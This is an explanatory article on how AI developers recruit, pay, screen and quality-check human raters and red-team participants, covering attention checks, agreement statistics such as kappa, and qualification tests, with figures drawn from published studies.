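# Screening and quality control of human raters and red-team participants

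## Who rates and red-teams AI systems, and what can go wrong with their work

AI developers and researchers choose the people who judge or attack their models, check those people's work, and decide whose data to keep. Raters, also called labelers, annotators or crowdworkers, are people whom a developer pays or invites to judge model outputs. Red-teamers try to make a model behave badly so that the developer can find and fix its faults. A screen is any rule for deciding who may start, who may continue, or whose data count. Many screening and quality-control methods are older than language models. Survey researchers have long had to deal with respondents who click through a questionnaire without reading it, and much of the evidence on attention comes from survey research.

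### What raters and red-teamers produce

Raters compare outputs, score them, flag faults in them, and write example answers. About 40 contractors did all four for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how they wrote answers to prompts, ranked several outputs for the same prompt, scored outputs from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and flagged problems such as invented facts, violent content or harmful advice.

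OpenAI trained the language model to imitate the written answers, which covered about 13,000 prompts. It used the rankings, on about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. The difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a rater would prefer one to the other, so a gap of 1 means a roughly 73% chance that the rater would prefer the higher-scoring response. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high scores on some 31,000 prompts with no human labels. No person checks individual answers at that stage. If the raters tended to favour long replies, for example, the reward model could apply that preference to prompts no rater saw.

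Raters also supplied the main measure of success, how often they preferred the new model's outputs. At the largest model size, they preferred them to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This result depends somewhat on who the raters were. When the researchers split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four, the models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in those four groups and 69.6% of the choices made by raters in the fifth. The drop is small, but the models got more than a quarter of choices wrong even for the raters they were trained on.

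Red-teamers attack an AI system and judge its responses. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual record, which contains the prompt and response, a category, a risk level, and notes on why the red-teamer chose that level. Developers use these records when making release decisions and turn them into tests they can run again. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the red-teamers' and used a classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one.

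Poor work is harder to notice in red-teaming than in rating. A careless rater leaves wrong entries in the data, where someone may find them, but a careless red-teamer may leave nothing to find. A short list of findings could mean that the model is robust or that the red-teamers made little effort. Some red-teamers also grade their own attacks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) notes that several hundred untrained crowdworkers in an early Anthropic exercise both probed the chatbot and assessed its replies for harm, so their mistakes of judgement directly affected the measurement.

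### The pools and what their pay rewards

A pool is the population from which a project draws its people, such as one platform's workers in one country. Open crowdwork platforms are the easiest pools to reach. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, researchers post small tasks and pay for each one completed, which rewards speed (and, in red-teaming, quick low-effort attacks). Prolific, a platform popular with academics, steers researchers towards an hourly rate. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted labelling, paid the recommended $12 an hour. But the hourly rate depends on an estimate of how long the work takes. For *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), Prolific participants received $5 for a writing study that took 25 minutes on average. That is $12 an hour for the average person and $25 an hour for someone who finished in 12 minutes. The instructions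 also promised a bonus for quality, but the researchers gave everyone the same $1 because they did not want to grade stories subjectively.

Clients on freelance sites such as Upwork can see a candidate's history and interview them, but freelancers paid a fixed amount per batch still have an incentive to hurry. Those who labelled data for *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) earned $5 per 40 samples, which the researchers estimated would take half an hour at most. Some projects also raise the rate for larger volumes. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test for language models, offered contributors of exam questions $0.50 per question for 300 to 500 questions and $0.70 for 1,201 to 2,000, with small bonuses for covering more subjects. Contributors could choose co-authorship instead of money. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test built from office-software tasks, rewarded speed more carefully. The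 fastest quarter of annotators each day earned 1.5 times the base salary and the next quarter earned 1.25 times, but only annotators whose work had passed a quality check assessed by experts could compete.

Labelling vendors employ or manage the workers, and the developer deals mostly with the vendor. For *SAM 3* (2025), Meta's model for finding objects in images, the vendor set an hourly wage. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but does not directly reward care, and it leaves the developer dependent on the vendor's supervision. Large developers appear to have moved towards using vendors. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers obtain their data, found that Anthropic's early work used mainly US workers on Mechanical Turk and later Upwork, while its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 refer to "data work platforms" that engage and manage the people who choose outputs,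 evaluate them and test models adversarially.

Red-teaming draws on more kinds of people. Some are employees, who have secure salaries but may be unable to refuse the work or speak publicly about what they find. Others are invited experts. OpenAI asked more than 50 to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, most of them from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that polices abuse on online platforms. According to Gillespie and colleagues, instead of paying such experts, companies often offer them reputation, job prospects or credits for using the model. Early access also gives red-teamers a head start in their own research or business, which Ahmad and colleagues list as a risk. Developers also take applicants from the public. Anthropic invited 405 people, most of them through an announcement on its website, to attack the safeguards that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes.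 In a still more open exercise, over 2,000 volunteers, some of them children, attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023.

Human red-teaming has no standard for participants' expertise, time or incentives. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming works, 38 of which relied on people. Some of these stated no expertise requirement, while others used licensed professionals, and time ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some organisers paid a fixed sum, some offered prizes, and others appealed to participants to help make AI safer. Presumably, a prize attracts people who expect to win and rewards whatever the judges count as a successful attack, while an appeal to safety attracts people who already care about it.

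### Six causes of a bad answer

When a rater marks response B as better and nearly everyone else prefers A, the disagreement can have several quite different causes, and a screen that detects one may be useless against another.

| Cause | What happened | Screen that could detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not reading | The rater clicked without taking in the text | Attention checks: items that anyone who reads them can answer |
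| Misunderstanding the task | The rater read carefully but applied the wrong rule, such as judging politeness when the guidelines asked for accuracy | Questions about the instructions; practice items with feedback |
| Lacking the skill | The rater knew the rule but could not apply it, for example to a chemistry protocol | A qualification test of skill or judgement before the real work |
| Saving effort | The rater could have done the work properly and took a shortcut | Gold questions: real items with answers fixed in advance, hidden among the rest; records of time spent |
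| Fraud | The person gave a false location or credentials, ran several accounts, or had software answer | Identity and location checks; comparison of answers across accounts |
| Honest disagreement | A careful, capable rater weighed the two responses differently | None, since there is no error to detect; several ratings per item make the split visible |

It can be hard to tell why a rater gave a particular answer. A rater who fails a gold question may have misread it, misunderstood the guidelines, or lacked the knowledge. Giving a rater the same item twice helps somewhat. Someone clicking at random will often change their answer, while someone who misunderstood the guidelines tends to make the same mistake both times. Honest disagreement is also usually stable, but it is concentrated on items where other careful raters disagree too. These patterns can't settle the cause of a single answer,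 so judging a rater with much confidence requires a run of answers.

Lack of skill is probably the cause of poor work that will grow. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models reason better in specialised fields, people will need more knowledge to judge how risky an output is. An attention check cannot detect whether someone has this knowledge, because a layman can follow an instruction to tick "strongly agree" as easily as a biologist can.

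Whether disagreement is honest depends partly on what the developer wanted from the rater. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (the training method described above), contrasts two projects from the same year, OpenAI's InstructGPT and one by Anthropic. OpenAI filtered its raters on agreement, among other things. Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them on agreement, though it banned a few who produced very poor data. A rater who departs from the researchers has made a mistake if the rater's job is to extend the researchers' own judgement to more cases. But if the researchers left the question open and want raters' answers as evidence, the same answer is data, and screening it out does harm.

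### Agreement, accuracy and kappa

Most screens compare answers. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two people, or a rater and the researchers, give the same answer. Accuracy is the share of items on which a rater gives the correct answer, so it is defined only for items that have one. Agreement is easier to measure, so researchers often use it in place of accuracy, but it is a poor substitute when raters make the same mistake, such as misreading the guidelines in the same way.

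Raw agreement also includes luck. Chance-corrected agreement takes out the part that guessing would produce. The usual formula for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label the same 100 responses, each calling 50 harmful and 50 harmless, and they agree on 80. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen "harmful" 25% of the time and "harmless" 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the raters covered 60% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. Fleiss's kappa applies a similar idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and ordered scales.

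The correction matters most when one answer is rare, as is normal in safety work. If a second pair of raters judges the same 100 responses, and each flags only ten as harmful with no overlap, they still agree that 80 are harmless. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11. A report of "80% agreement" would be true of both pairs, even though the second pair never agreed that a response was harmful.

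A low alpha does not always mean that the raters are bad. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues had pairs of people read research papers and record what each paper disclosed about its annotators. The pairs agreed 87.3% of the time on whether a paper described screening of crowdworkers, with an alpha of 0.67. They agreed slightly more often, 88.7% of the time, on whether it gave the annotators' country of origin, yet alpha was −0.05. Hardly any paper gave the country, so nearly all of the agreement was on "no". The negative alpha is unstable because there were so few positive cases, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against taking it for real disagreement.

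### Four points at which screens act

Researchers can screen participants at recruitment, in tests before the work, during the work, and in the analysis afterwards. Recruitment filters use records the platform already has. The writing study on Prolific admitted only people with at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%, meaning that earlier clients had accepted nearly all their work. This filter costs the researcher almost nothing, but it measures quality only indirectly, because a client who never checked the work will have approved bad work along with good.

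Testing measures performance on the task itself. The Upwork freelancers in *Beyond Fact Retrieval* had a ten-minute interview, studied ten worked examples, and then had to get nine of ten new items right. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* took four test questions from items on which earlier raters had agreed very strongly, which protects people with unusual but defensible opinions from being screened out. But such items are probably easy, so they should detect inattention or gross misunderstanding better than poor judgement on subtle cases.

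A person who passes a test can still get tired or bored, so checks are also needed during the work. In the Upwork project, a second person, the verifier, labelled every item again. The *SAM 3* team met its vendor every week, kept a list of ambiguous cases, and revised the guidelines as new cases turned up. The team reports that the vendor could then give individual annotators feedback, which reduced repeated errors. Much of that effort went into correcting misunderstandings, the cause of errors that a developer can address without removing anyone.

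By the analysis stage, researchers have each rater's whole record. They can drop a rater, take a majority vote, or bring in an expert to settle disputes. But they have already paid for the data, and they can see how each exclusion would change the result, so they have good reason to fix the rules beforehand.

### How often researchers report these screens

Kunilovskaya and colleagues offer the broadest count so far for natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the field's main conferences from 2018 to 2025 for 34 terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details. Their count covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers. On 41 separate papers coded by hand, the model matched the human coders' agreed answers 79.9% of the time (alpha 0.61),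 about as often as two human coders matched each other (79.2%, alpha 0.59).

Papers described some form of annotator training for 18.7% of tasks, and even a trial round or earlier experience with the tool counted as training. The share rose from 12.9% in 2018–2021 to 21.0% in 2022–2025.

Among tasks that used crowdworkers, the share for which papers reported screening rose from about 52% (186 of 358) in the earlier period to about 72% (341 of 476) in the later one. As a share of all tasks, it fell from 24.3% to 17.9%, because crowdsourcing itself fell from 46.7% of tasks to 25.0%. The 52% and 72% may be slightly too high, since some of the screened tasks could have used mixed groups of crowdworkers and others; adding every mixed task to the base gives 51% and 64%. Either way, papers describe no screening for a substantial minority of recent crowdsourced tasks, not even a minimum approval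 rate.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that a study may have screened its raters even if the paper doesn't describe it, and researchers may well not mention a filter that took one click to set. However, a keyword search favours papers that emphasise their human annotation, so the true rates across the field may be lower. Papers gave less detail on quality control for tasks in which people evaluated model outputs than for tasks that built datasets. The removal of bad data after collection is the hardest practice to measure. Papers reported it for 28.1% of tasks in the earlier period and 23.9% in the later, but the human coders reading those papers agreed little on whether it had happened (alpha = 0.19).

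## Attention checks and what they detect

Careless answers often look like careful ones. If the better of two responses appears on the left half the time, a rater who always clicks left will be right half the time without reading either response. Researchers therefore add attention checks, mostly to detect satisficing, the survey researchers' term for settling on the first acceptable answer to save effort. A satisficer may skim the instructions and then answer sensibly, or may click at random.

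### The kinds of check

An instructed-response item specifies the answer participants should select. The Association for Psychological Science offers the example "Select 'strongly disagree' for this item." These items are easy to write and score, and they fit into any block of rating scales. However, someone clicking at random on a seven-point scale has a one-in-seven chance of passing each one.

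An instructional manipulation check hides an instruction in a longer text. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, introduced the method with a page that seemed to ask which sports people took part in. The text included an instruction to ignore the list and click the page's title instead, so anyone who went straight to the list failed. Kung et al. (2018) note that such items tend to be elaborate, and report that the simpler instructed-response items have been very successful at screening out careless respondents.

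The length of the text probably affects what the check measures. Oppenheimer and colleagues also tried a short version, a rating scale with two sentences telling people to click a small blue circle instead of the numbers. About 7% of more than 1,000 undergraduates clicked a number, whereas 14% to 46% of people in other samples failed the long version. Those samples differed in other ways, but the long version may also detect people who read questions and skip anything that looks like boilerplate. Skipping such text is a serious fault in a rater who has to apply twenty pages of guidelines, but it matters much less when the whole task is a single question. Oppenheimer and colleagues advise making the check resemble the rest of the work.

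A bogus item is a statement with only one sensible answer, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". It contains no instruction, so it looks more like an ordinary question. But people don't always take such statements literally, and when researchers had participants think aloud while answering them, some gave reasonable justifications for the "wrong" answer. Careless respondents can also pass. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" all the way down the page will fail the leprechaun item but pass any item whose right answer is "strongly agree".

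Comprehension questions ask about the instructions or other material participants have just read. A developer whose guidelines put accuracy above tone might ask which response should win if the friendlier one contains a false claim. A rater who gets this wrong may have skipped the guidelines or misunderstood them. Either way, the developer learns more than it would from a nonsense question, because it has found a problem it can fix before rating starts.

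Researchers can also look for indirect signs of carelessness without adding any items. Someone who chooses between two 300-word responses in five seconds can't have read both. Other signs are long runs of identical answers, known as straightlining, and empty or meaningless comments. Looking for these signs takes no extra time from participants, but the signs are harder to interpret. A slow participant may have left the page open during a break, and identical answers may be honest if the questions are similar.

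### Whether people who fail give worse data

To test whether their attention check identified people who gave bad data, Oppenheimer and colleagues repeated two experiments with well-known results. In one, 213 participants at New York University imagined sitting on a hot beach while a friend offered to fetch them a soda. Some read that the soda would come from a fancy resort and others from a run-down grocery store, and all stated the most they would pay. Earlier research had found that people would pay more for a drink from the resort. The two versions differed by only a few words, so someone who skimmed might miss where the soda came from. The attention check came after this task, so it could not have influenced the prices.

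About 46% of participants failed the check. Across the whole sample, the source of the soda made no significant difference to the price. Those who passed gave an average price of $3.04 for the resort and $2.05 for the store. Those who failed averaged $2.43 for the resort and $3.05 for the store, but their prices varied so much that this difference was not significant. The other experiment tested whether having paid for a ticket affected people's willingness to go to a football game in freezing weather, and it showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Excluding the participants who failed made the expected effects easier to see.

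This doesn't quite prove that those who passed and those who failed responded differently. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another by chance, and when Oppenheimer and colleagues tested the difference between the groups directly, it was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.125 and p = 0.349). There is firmer evidence that people who failed gave noisier data. The unexplained variance in their soda prices was more than seven times as large as among those who passed. They were also less consistent on a personality questionnaire in which some questions had reversed wording. Answers to the normal and reversed questions should correlate negatively, and the correlation was −0.57 among those who passed but only −0.28 among those who failed.

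Asking participants how hard they had tried would not have identified those who failed the attention check. Those who failed rated their motivation at 5.5 out of 9, compared with 5.6 for those who passed, even though they finished faster, in an average of 153 seconds rather than 191.

It was still possible that people who fail such checks really don't care where a soda comes from. Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore gave 144 new participants the check at the start and made anyone who failed try again until they passed. Fifty people failed at first, but 35 of them passed on the second attempt and all had passed by the fifth. They then offered $3.23 for the resort soda and $2.13 for the store's, a gap similar to that among people who had passed the first time ($2.96 and $2.02). No group in this experiment failed and continued without a prompt, so the comparison with unprompted people has to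 use the first experiment. Still, the obvious explanation is that the people who failed in the first experiment had not read the question properly.

Inattention seems to depend heavily on circumstances. Among Stanford students and visiting high-school students with no plans to study psychology, 28.7% failed a paper version of the check when unsupervised, compared with 14.0% in a separate group of such students with a supervisor present. Oppenheimer and colleagues recommend putting a check early and using it to make careless participants more careful, which also avoids losing their data. For a developer, this costs less than replacing them, at least when the cause is haste and not bad faith.

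Earlier research had found that attention checks make people more attentive and systematic in the tasks that follow, according to *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, by Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues. They placed a check either before or after questions known to produce context effects, in which the surrounding questions or wording influence an answer. Seeing the check first did not weaken these effects. So a developer shouldn't assume that one check at the start will stop raters from taking shortcuts for the rest of the session.

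### Different checks flag different people

Careless respondents don't all behave alike. Meade and Craig (2012), in *Identifying Careless Responses in Survey Data*, compared several ways of detecting them, mainly in a sample of 386 undergraduates who completed a long online survey. They used special check items, the consistency of answers to related questions, unusual combinations of answers, response times, and students' own reports of their diligence. They estimated that 10% to 12% of the students had answered carelessly. Some had answered more or less at random, while others had given long runs of the same answer, and no single measure detected both patterns well.

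Someone who ticks "agree" forty times in a row gives consistent answers to questions that mean the same thing, so a consistency measure may miss them unless some questions have reversed wording. Someone who clicks at random produces no long runs of identical answers, so a check for long runs may miss them. Meade and Craig recommend including instructed-response items in the survey and also checking the answers for inconsistency and unusual patterns.

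In *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?*, Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) found that hidden-instruction questions, which they call screeners, reveal inattentive respondents and reduce noise, but that using a single screener is not the most effective way to improve the data. They recommend using several and reporting results at different levels of attention, partly because people who pass differ politically from those who fail. Treating attention as a scale seems right, since someone who is paying attention half the time will pass a single check half the time, but four in a row only about 6% of the time if the lapses are independent.

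### People who pass can still give poor data

The strongest evidence against relying on attention checks comes from *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025). Researchers rarely know how good their remaining data are after removing the people who failed, so Shimoni and Axelrod designed a survey to measure this. Between May and September 2024, they asked American Mechanical Turk workers eight questions about their mobile phone use, each in two wordings that a careful person should answer in much the same way. For each worker, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of answers, which would be near 1 for a very consistent person and near 0 for someone answering at random.

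They compared three groups. One had no entry requirement (305 people), one required an approval rate of at least 95% (296 people), and one admitted only "master workers" (59 people), whom Amazon selects for good performance across many tasks. All three groups also answered five catch items on the same seven-point scale:

- two sums, such as 17 − 12
- two statements that call for agreement, such as that a runner who has finished a marathon in extreme heat is likely to be tired
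- one statement that calls for disagreement, that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad

Nearly everyone got the sums right. In the two groups without master workers, only about 40% also agreed clearly enough with both sensible statements, and fewer than 20% passed all five items, compared with at least 90% of the master workers. The scoring was strict, since choosing 5 out of 7 for the tired runner counted as a failure, as did choosing 2 for the cancer patient. That may have inflated the failure rate somewhat, but the master workers were scored the same way.

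Removing the few workers who missed the sums left the average correlation almost unchanged, probably because a line of numbers stands out in a page of text and even a careless person notices it. Filtering on the sensible statements removed far more people but helped little more. In the group with no entry requirement, it raised the average correlation from 0.11 to 0.16, compared with about 0.7 among master workers. The other groups reached a middling level only when Shimoni and Axelrod kept just the workers who had passed all five items, and even then the average stayed below 0.5.

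One absurd statement about cancer caught many more workers than two sensible statements did. Shimoni and Axelrod found that workers in the weaker groups varied their answers little from question to question. Someone who mostly chooses 6 or 7 will pass both sensible statements without reading them but fail the cancer item, where the only passing answer is 1. A set of checks should therefore include items whose correct answers lie at opposite ends of the scale. Looking for perfect straightlining would have caught far fewer workers, since only about 4% of those in the weaker groups gave the same answer to every question or to all but one.

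A repeat with 647 new people and a questionnaire about boredom gave similar results, though workers who passed all five items came somewhat closer to the master workers. Requiring a 95% approval rate made no significant difference in the main experiment. The strict filter is expensive because a researcher who pays everyone and keeps fewer than one in five pays more than five participants for each one kept. Recruiting master workers would be cheaper, since Amazon charges an extra 5% of the participant's pay for them, although nobody outside Amazon seems to know how many there are.

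The correlation is an imperfect measure of care. It can be low for an honest person who feels much the same about all eight questions, because their answers in both sets vary little. This could explain part of the gap between groups, but not why so many people failed to agree that marathon runners get tired.

People who pass an attention check can still submit written answers that mostly match text found online. In *Assessing construct reliability through open-ended survey response analysis*, Koralesky, von Keyserlingk and Weary (2025) analysed four Mechanical Turk surveys from 2021 and 2022 about genetic engineering in farm animals. They first removed incomplete responses, people who failed an instructed-response item, and people who wrote nothing or nonsense such as "engineered animals are numerals". They then checked the remaining comments with the plagiarism detector Turnitin. Of the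 3,771 people left, 837 (22%) had written comments that mostly matched online sources. The share ranged from 18% to 35% across the four surveys.

Some of these people may have meant well, since looking up a term like "gene editing" is not obviously dishonest when a survey asks how you understand it. But those who copied were also less consistent on the surveys' rating scales, which suggests that many of them were making little effort throughout. Response times would not have identified them. They took about as long as everyone else in two of the surveys, were slower in another (5 minutes 19 seconds on average, against 4 minutes 26 seconds), and were faster in the last (6 minutes 24 seconds, against 8 minutes 5 seconds). Checking comments against web pages would also work less well now, because participants can ask a chatbot for a comment that matches no page.

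None of these experiments asked people to rate AI outputs, so applying their results to raters takes some inference. The limits of attention checks probably still apply, because passing one shows only that the person read that item at that moment. A rater can pass every check and still prefer the more confident of two wrong answers, lack the chemistry to spot a dangerous instruction, or lie about having a chemistry degree. Failing is more informative, especially when a rater fails several different checks, because few careful people do.

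### Attention tests in a preference dataset

Meta used attention tests on raters when it built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons between model responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes how 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose their favorite from sets of four responses. Meta wanted to record how people's preferences differ and told annotators to follow their own opinions rather than an external standard, so agreement with other annotators was a poor way to screen them.

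The attention tests avoided this problem by making three of the four responses irrelevant. For example, the prompt might ask for an essay for a high-school science project. One response would be an essay, and the others would be a recipe, a joke and something about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Annotators with very different values should all choose the essay. The test also has the same format as the real task, as Oppenheimer and colleagues advise. However, an annotator who only glances at the first line of each response will pass, and one who clicks at random will pass a quarter of the time.

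Every annotator first completed ten training tasks, and 9.4% of these were attention tests. Meta removed anyone who failed two or more. It also grouped annotators into "queues" of 500 from one country and language, and a queue could not start the real work until its members had passed at least 85% of their attention tests.

The individual rule can't have removed many people during training. At 9.4% of ten tasks, annotators received slightly less than one test each on average, and someone who saw only one test could not have failed two. The queue rule used more data, since a full queue would have taken about 470 tests, but it was a loose standard. If careful annotators always passed and random clickers passed a quarter of the time, a queue in which one person in five clicked at random would still reach 85%. A rule like this is better at revealing a problem that affects a whole group, such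 as confusing instructions or a bad translation, than at finding careless individuals.

Meta's other main check was to ask annotators why they had chosen a response. In training, they had to give a reason at every turn of the conversation. Auditors from Meta and the vendor graded the reasons in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality. A queue could advance only if at least 85% of its reasons were graded medium or high. During the real work, Meta asked for reasons on 28% of annotations. It removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, pasted in text, or appeared to have used AI to write them.

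Zhang and colleagues report that Meta removed more than 350 annotators for failing multiple quality or performance checks. They give no breakdown, but each person took so few attention tests that the audits of written reasons presumably accounted for most of the removals. Writing a reason is a much harder test than spotting a cruise among essays, because the annotator has to refer to something in the responses. It also favors fluent writers, and since Meta required everyone to write their reasons in English, the auditors may partly have been grading annotators' English.

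### The cost of a two-failure rule

Removing people after two failures sounds lenient, but how lenient it is depends on how many checks they take. Suppose that every rater takes ten checks and that the results are independent. If p is the probability of passing each one, the probability of failing at least two is

1 − p¹⁰ − 10 × p⁹ × (1 − p)

The p¹⁰ term is the chance of passing all ten checks, and the last term is the chance of failing exactly one. A careful rater who passes each check with probability 0.95 has an 8.6% chance of failing two or more, compared with about 99% for an inattentive rater who passes each with probability 0.5. The table compares this rule with a stricter and a looser one.

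| Remove a rater after | Careful raters removed (p = 0.95) | Inattentive raters removed (p = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 failure in 10 | 40.1% | 99.9% |
| 2 failures in 10 | 8.6% | 98.9% |
| 3 failures in 10 | 1.2% | 94.5% |

An error rate of 8.6% removes many careful raters when most raters are careful. If 100 of 1,000 raters are inattentive, close to Meade and Craig's estimate for students, the two-failure rule removes 99 of them. It also removes about 78 of the 900 careful raters, so more than 40% of the people removed were doing good work. Waiting for a third failure would remove only about 10 careful raters, but would keep five or six inattentive ones. That seems better for most projects, particularly if several people rate each item.

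A fixed limit on failures also becomes harsher as people do more work. With twenty checks, a two-failure rule removes 26% of careful raters, and the most productive raters usually take the most checks. With only two checks, the same rule misses three-quarters of inattentive raters. A limit set as a share of the checks taken works better. A limit of four failures in twenty, the same share as two in ten, removes only 1.6% of careful raters and still removes 99.9% of inattentive ones.

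In practice, failures are not independent, so the rule is probably less fair than the calculation suggests. A careful rater who misunderstands one format, perhaps because the checks are in a second language, may fail every check of that kind, and the rule will count one misunderstanding several times. Mixing formats reduces this risk. Telling people what they got wrong after their first failure also reduces it, since most people who failed Oppenheimer and colleagues' check passed as soon as they had to try again.

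## Qualification tests and pass marks

Attention checks can't measure skill, so researchers give candidates a sample of the work before hiring them and compare their answers with a key, usually the researchers' own judgements. The pass mark is the lowest score that gets someone hired.

### How OpenAI and Meta tested their early raters

OpenAI's 2020 summarization project trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using labelers' choices between pairs of summaries. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and drafted instructions for a larger group, which they recruited through Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training, where they all labeled the same summaries. For some comparisons, they saw immediately which summary the researchers had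 chosen and why. OpenAI kept the labelers who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers, but it doesn't specify either standard in its account of the procedure.

Because candidates got feedback as they went, their scores partly measured how quickly they learned the researchers' standards. That seems sensible for a long project, where someone who starts badly but improves may be more useful than someone who starts a little better and does not improve.

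Any threshold for agreement had to be fairly modest, because OpenAI's own researchers often disagreed with each other. On one set of summaries they had not discussed, two researchers made the same choice 73% of the time, while labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

For InstructGPT, two years later, OpenAI wanted raters who would notice harmful outputs and be sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. It judged candidates on four criteria:

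- how often they agreed with the researchers about which prompts and outputs were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of several outputs for the same prompt
- how well they wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7
- which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for

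When hiring labelers for InstructGPT, OpenAI set cutoffs of 75% agreement with its researchers on flagging sensitive speech and on ranking model outputs, and 6 out of 7 for written answers to sensitive prompts. The cutoffs were soft, so a candidate slightly below one could still be hired. OpenAI also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech for, a question with no right answer. It could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used their responses to try to assemble a team that collectively covered many groups. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized data.

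Meta's procedure for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023, was longer and more formal. Candidates faced four tests.

| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Three timed parts on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in total | 90% on the first part to continue, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| Sensitive topics and ranking | 42 questions, including two written answers | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 for the written ones |
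| Quality judgements | 31 questions on grading answers and ranking several answers to one prompt | Agreement with Meta's preferences on more than 26 |
| Writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts, which Meta assessed by hand | An average score above 4 |

Written answers mattered a lot because Meta's annotators wrote training examples as well as ranking outputs. Someone who only ranks outputs may not need to write well.

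Meta's pass mark of at least 27 out of 31 (87%) was far above OpenAI's 75%, but Meta's raters were not necessarily better. Meta first collected answers to these questions from several members of its own team, and if it favoured questions on which they agreed, the test would have been easier than ordinary rating. A pass mark is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts would agree on the same items.

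Requiring people to pass several tests is also stricter than it appears from any single pass mark. If a strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of four tests, and the results are independent, that candidate will pass all four only 66% of the time. A candidate with a 50% chance on each test will pass all four 6% of the time. Meta's series probably kept out nearly all weak candidates but also lost some strong ones.

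### Tests and pass marks in 2026

More recent projects use the same basic method, but some test knowledge instead of agreement. Mondal, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!*, studied whether video talks about scientific papers helped viewers understand them. A viewer without the necessary background might not follow even a good talk, which would make the talk seem at fault. So for each of 20 papers, a language model wrote ten questions about what a viewer should already know, leaving out anything new in the paper.

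Candidates answered ten questions from memory, and OpenAI's GPT-4o compared their answers with reference answers that a language model had also written. Anyone who got at least seven right could judge talks on that paper. Mondal and colleagues chose this pass mark to balance strictness against keeping enough people. Of the 35 participants, 24 qualified. Two of the researchers checked the reference answers for only three papers, so mistakes in the answers for other papers could have counted against people who knew the subject.

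People can also pass a ten-question test by luck. Someone with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would reach the pass mark of seven about 17% of the time. Over 20 papers, that person could expect to qualify for three or four without properly knowing the background to any of them.

Yes-or-no questions are easier to pass by guessing than questions with more possible answers. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, gave annotators ten student-tutor exchanges, each with a proposed risk category to confirm or reject. The pass mark was eight out of ten, which someone guessing at random would reach about 5% of the time. All three annotators with PhD-level expertise passed, as did 24 of 33 crowdworkers from Prolific. The test items came from a separate pool, so annotators could not reuse remembered answers in the real work.

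*TIQA* (2026), a study of the quality of text in AI-generated images, also required eight out of ten, but its exam tested whether people had understood the instructions. Someone who failed might only have needed a better explanation.

A test can be much harder to pass when candidates must reach a separate mark on each of several skills. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) tested Prolific workers by having them score summaries on four dimensions of quality, using 20 samples that experts had already scored. Candidates needed a correlation of at least 0.65 with the experts' scores on every dimension, and 167 of 787 (21%) passed. A candidate with an 80% chance of reaching the mark on each dimension, independently of the others, would fail the test 59% of the time. People who do well on one dimension probably tend to do well on another, which would make failure less likely.

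Correlation also differs from agreement. A rater who scores every summary exactly one point below the experts correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. This is harmless if the developer only wants to know which summary is best, but it matters if a score of 2 out of 5 triggers a safety review and a score of 3 does not.

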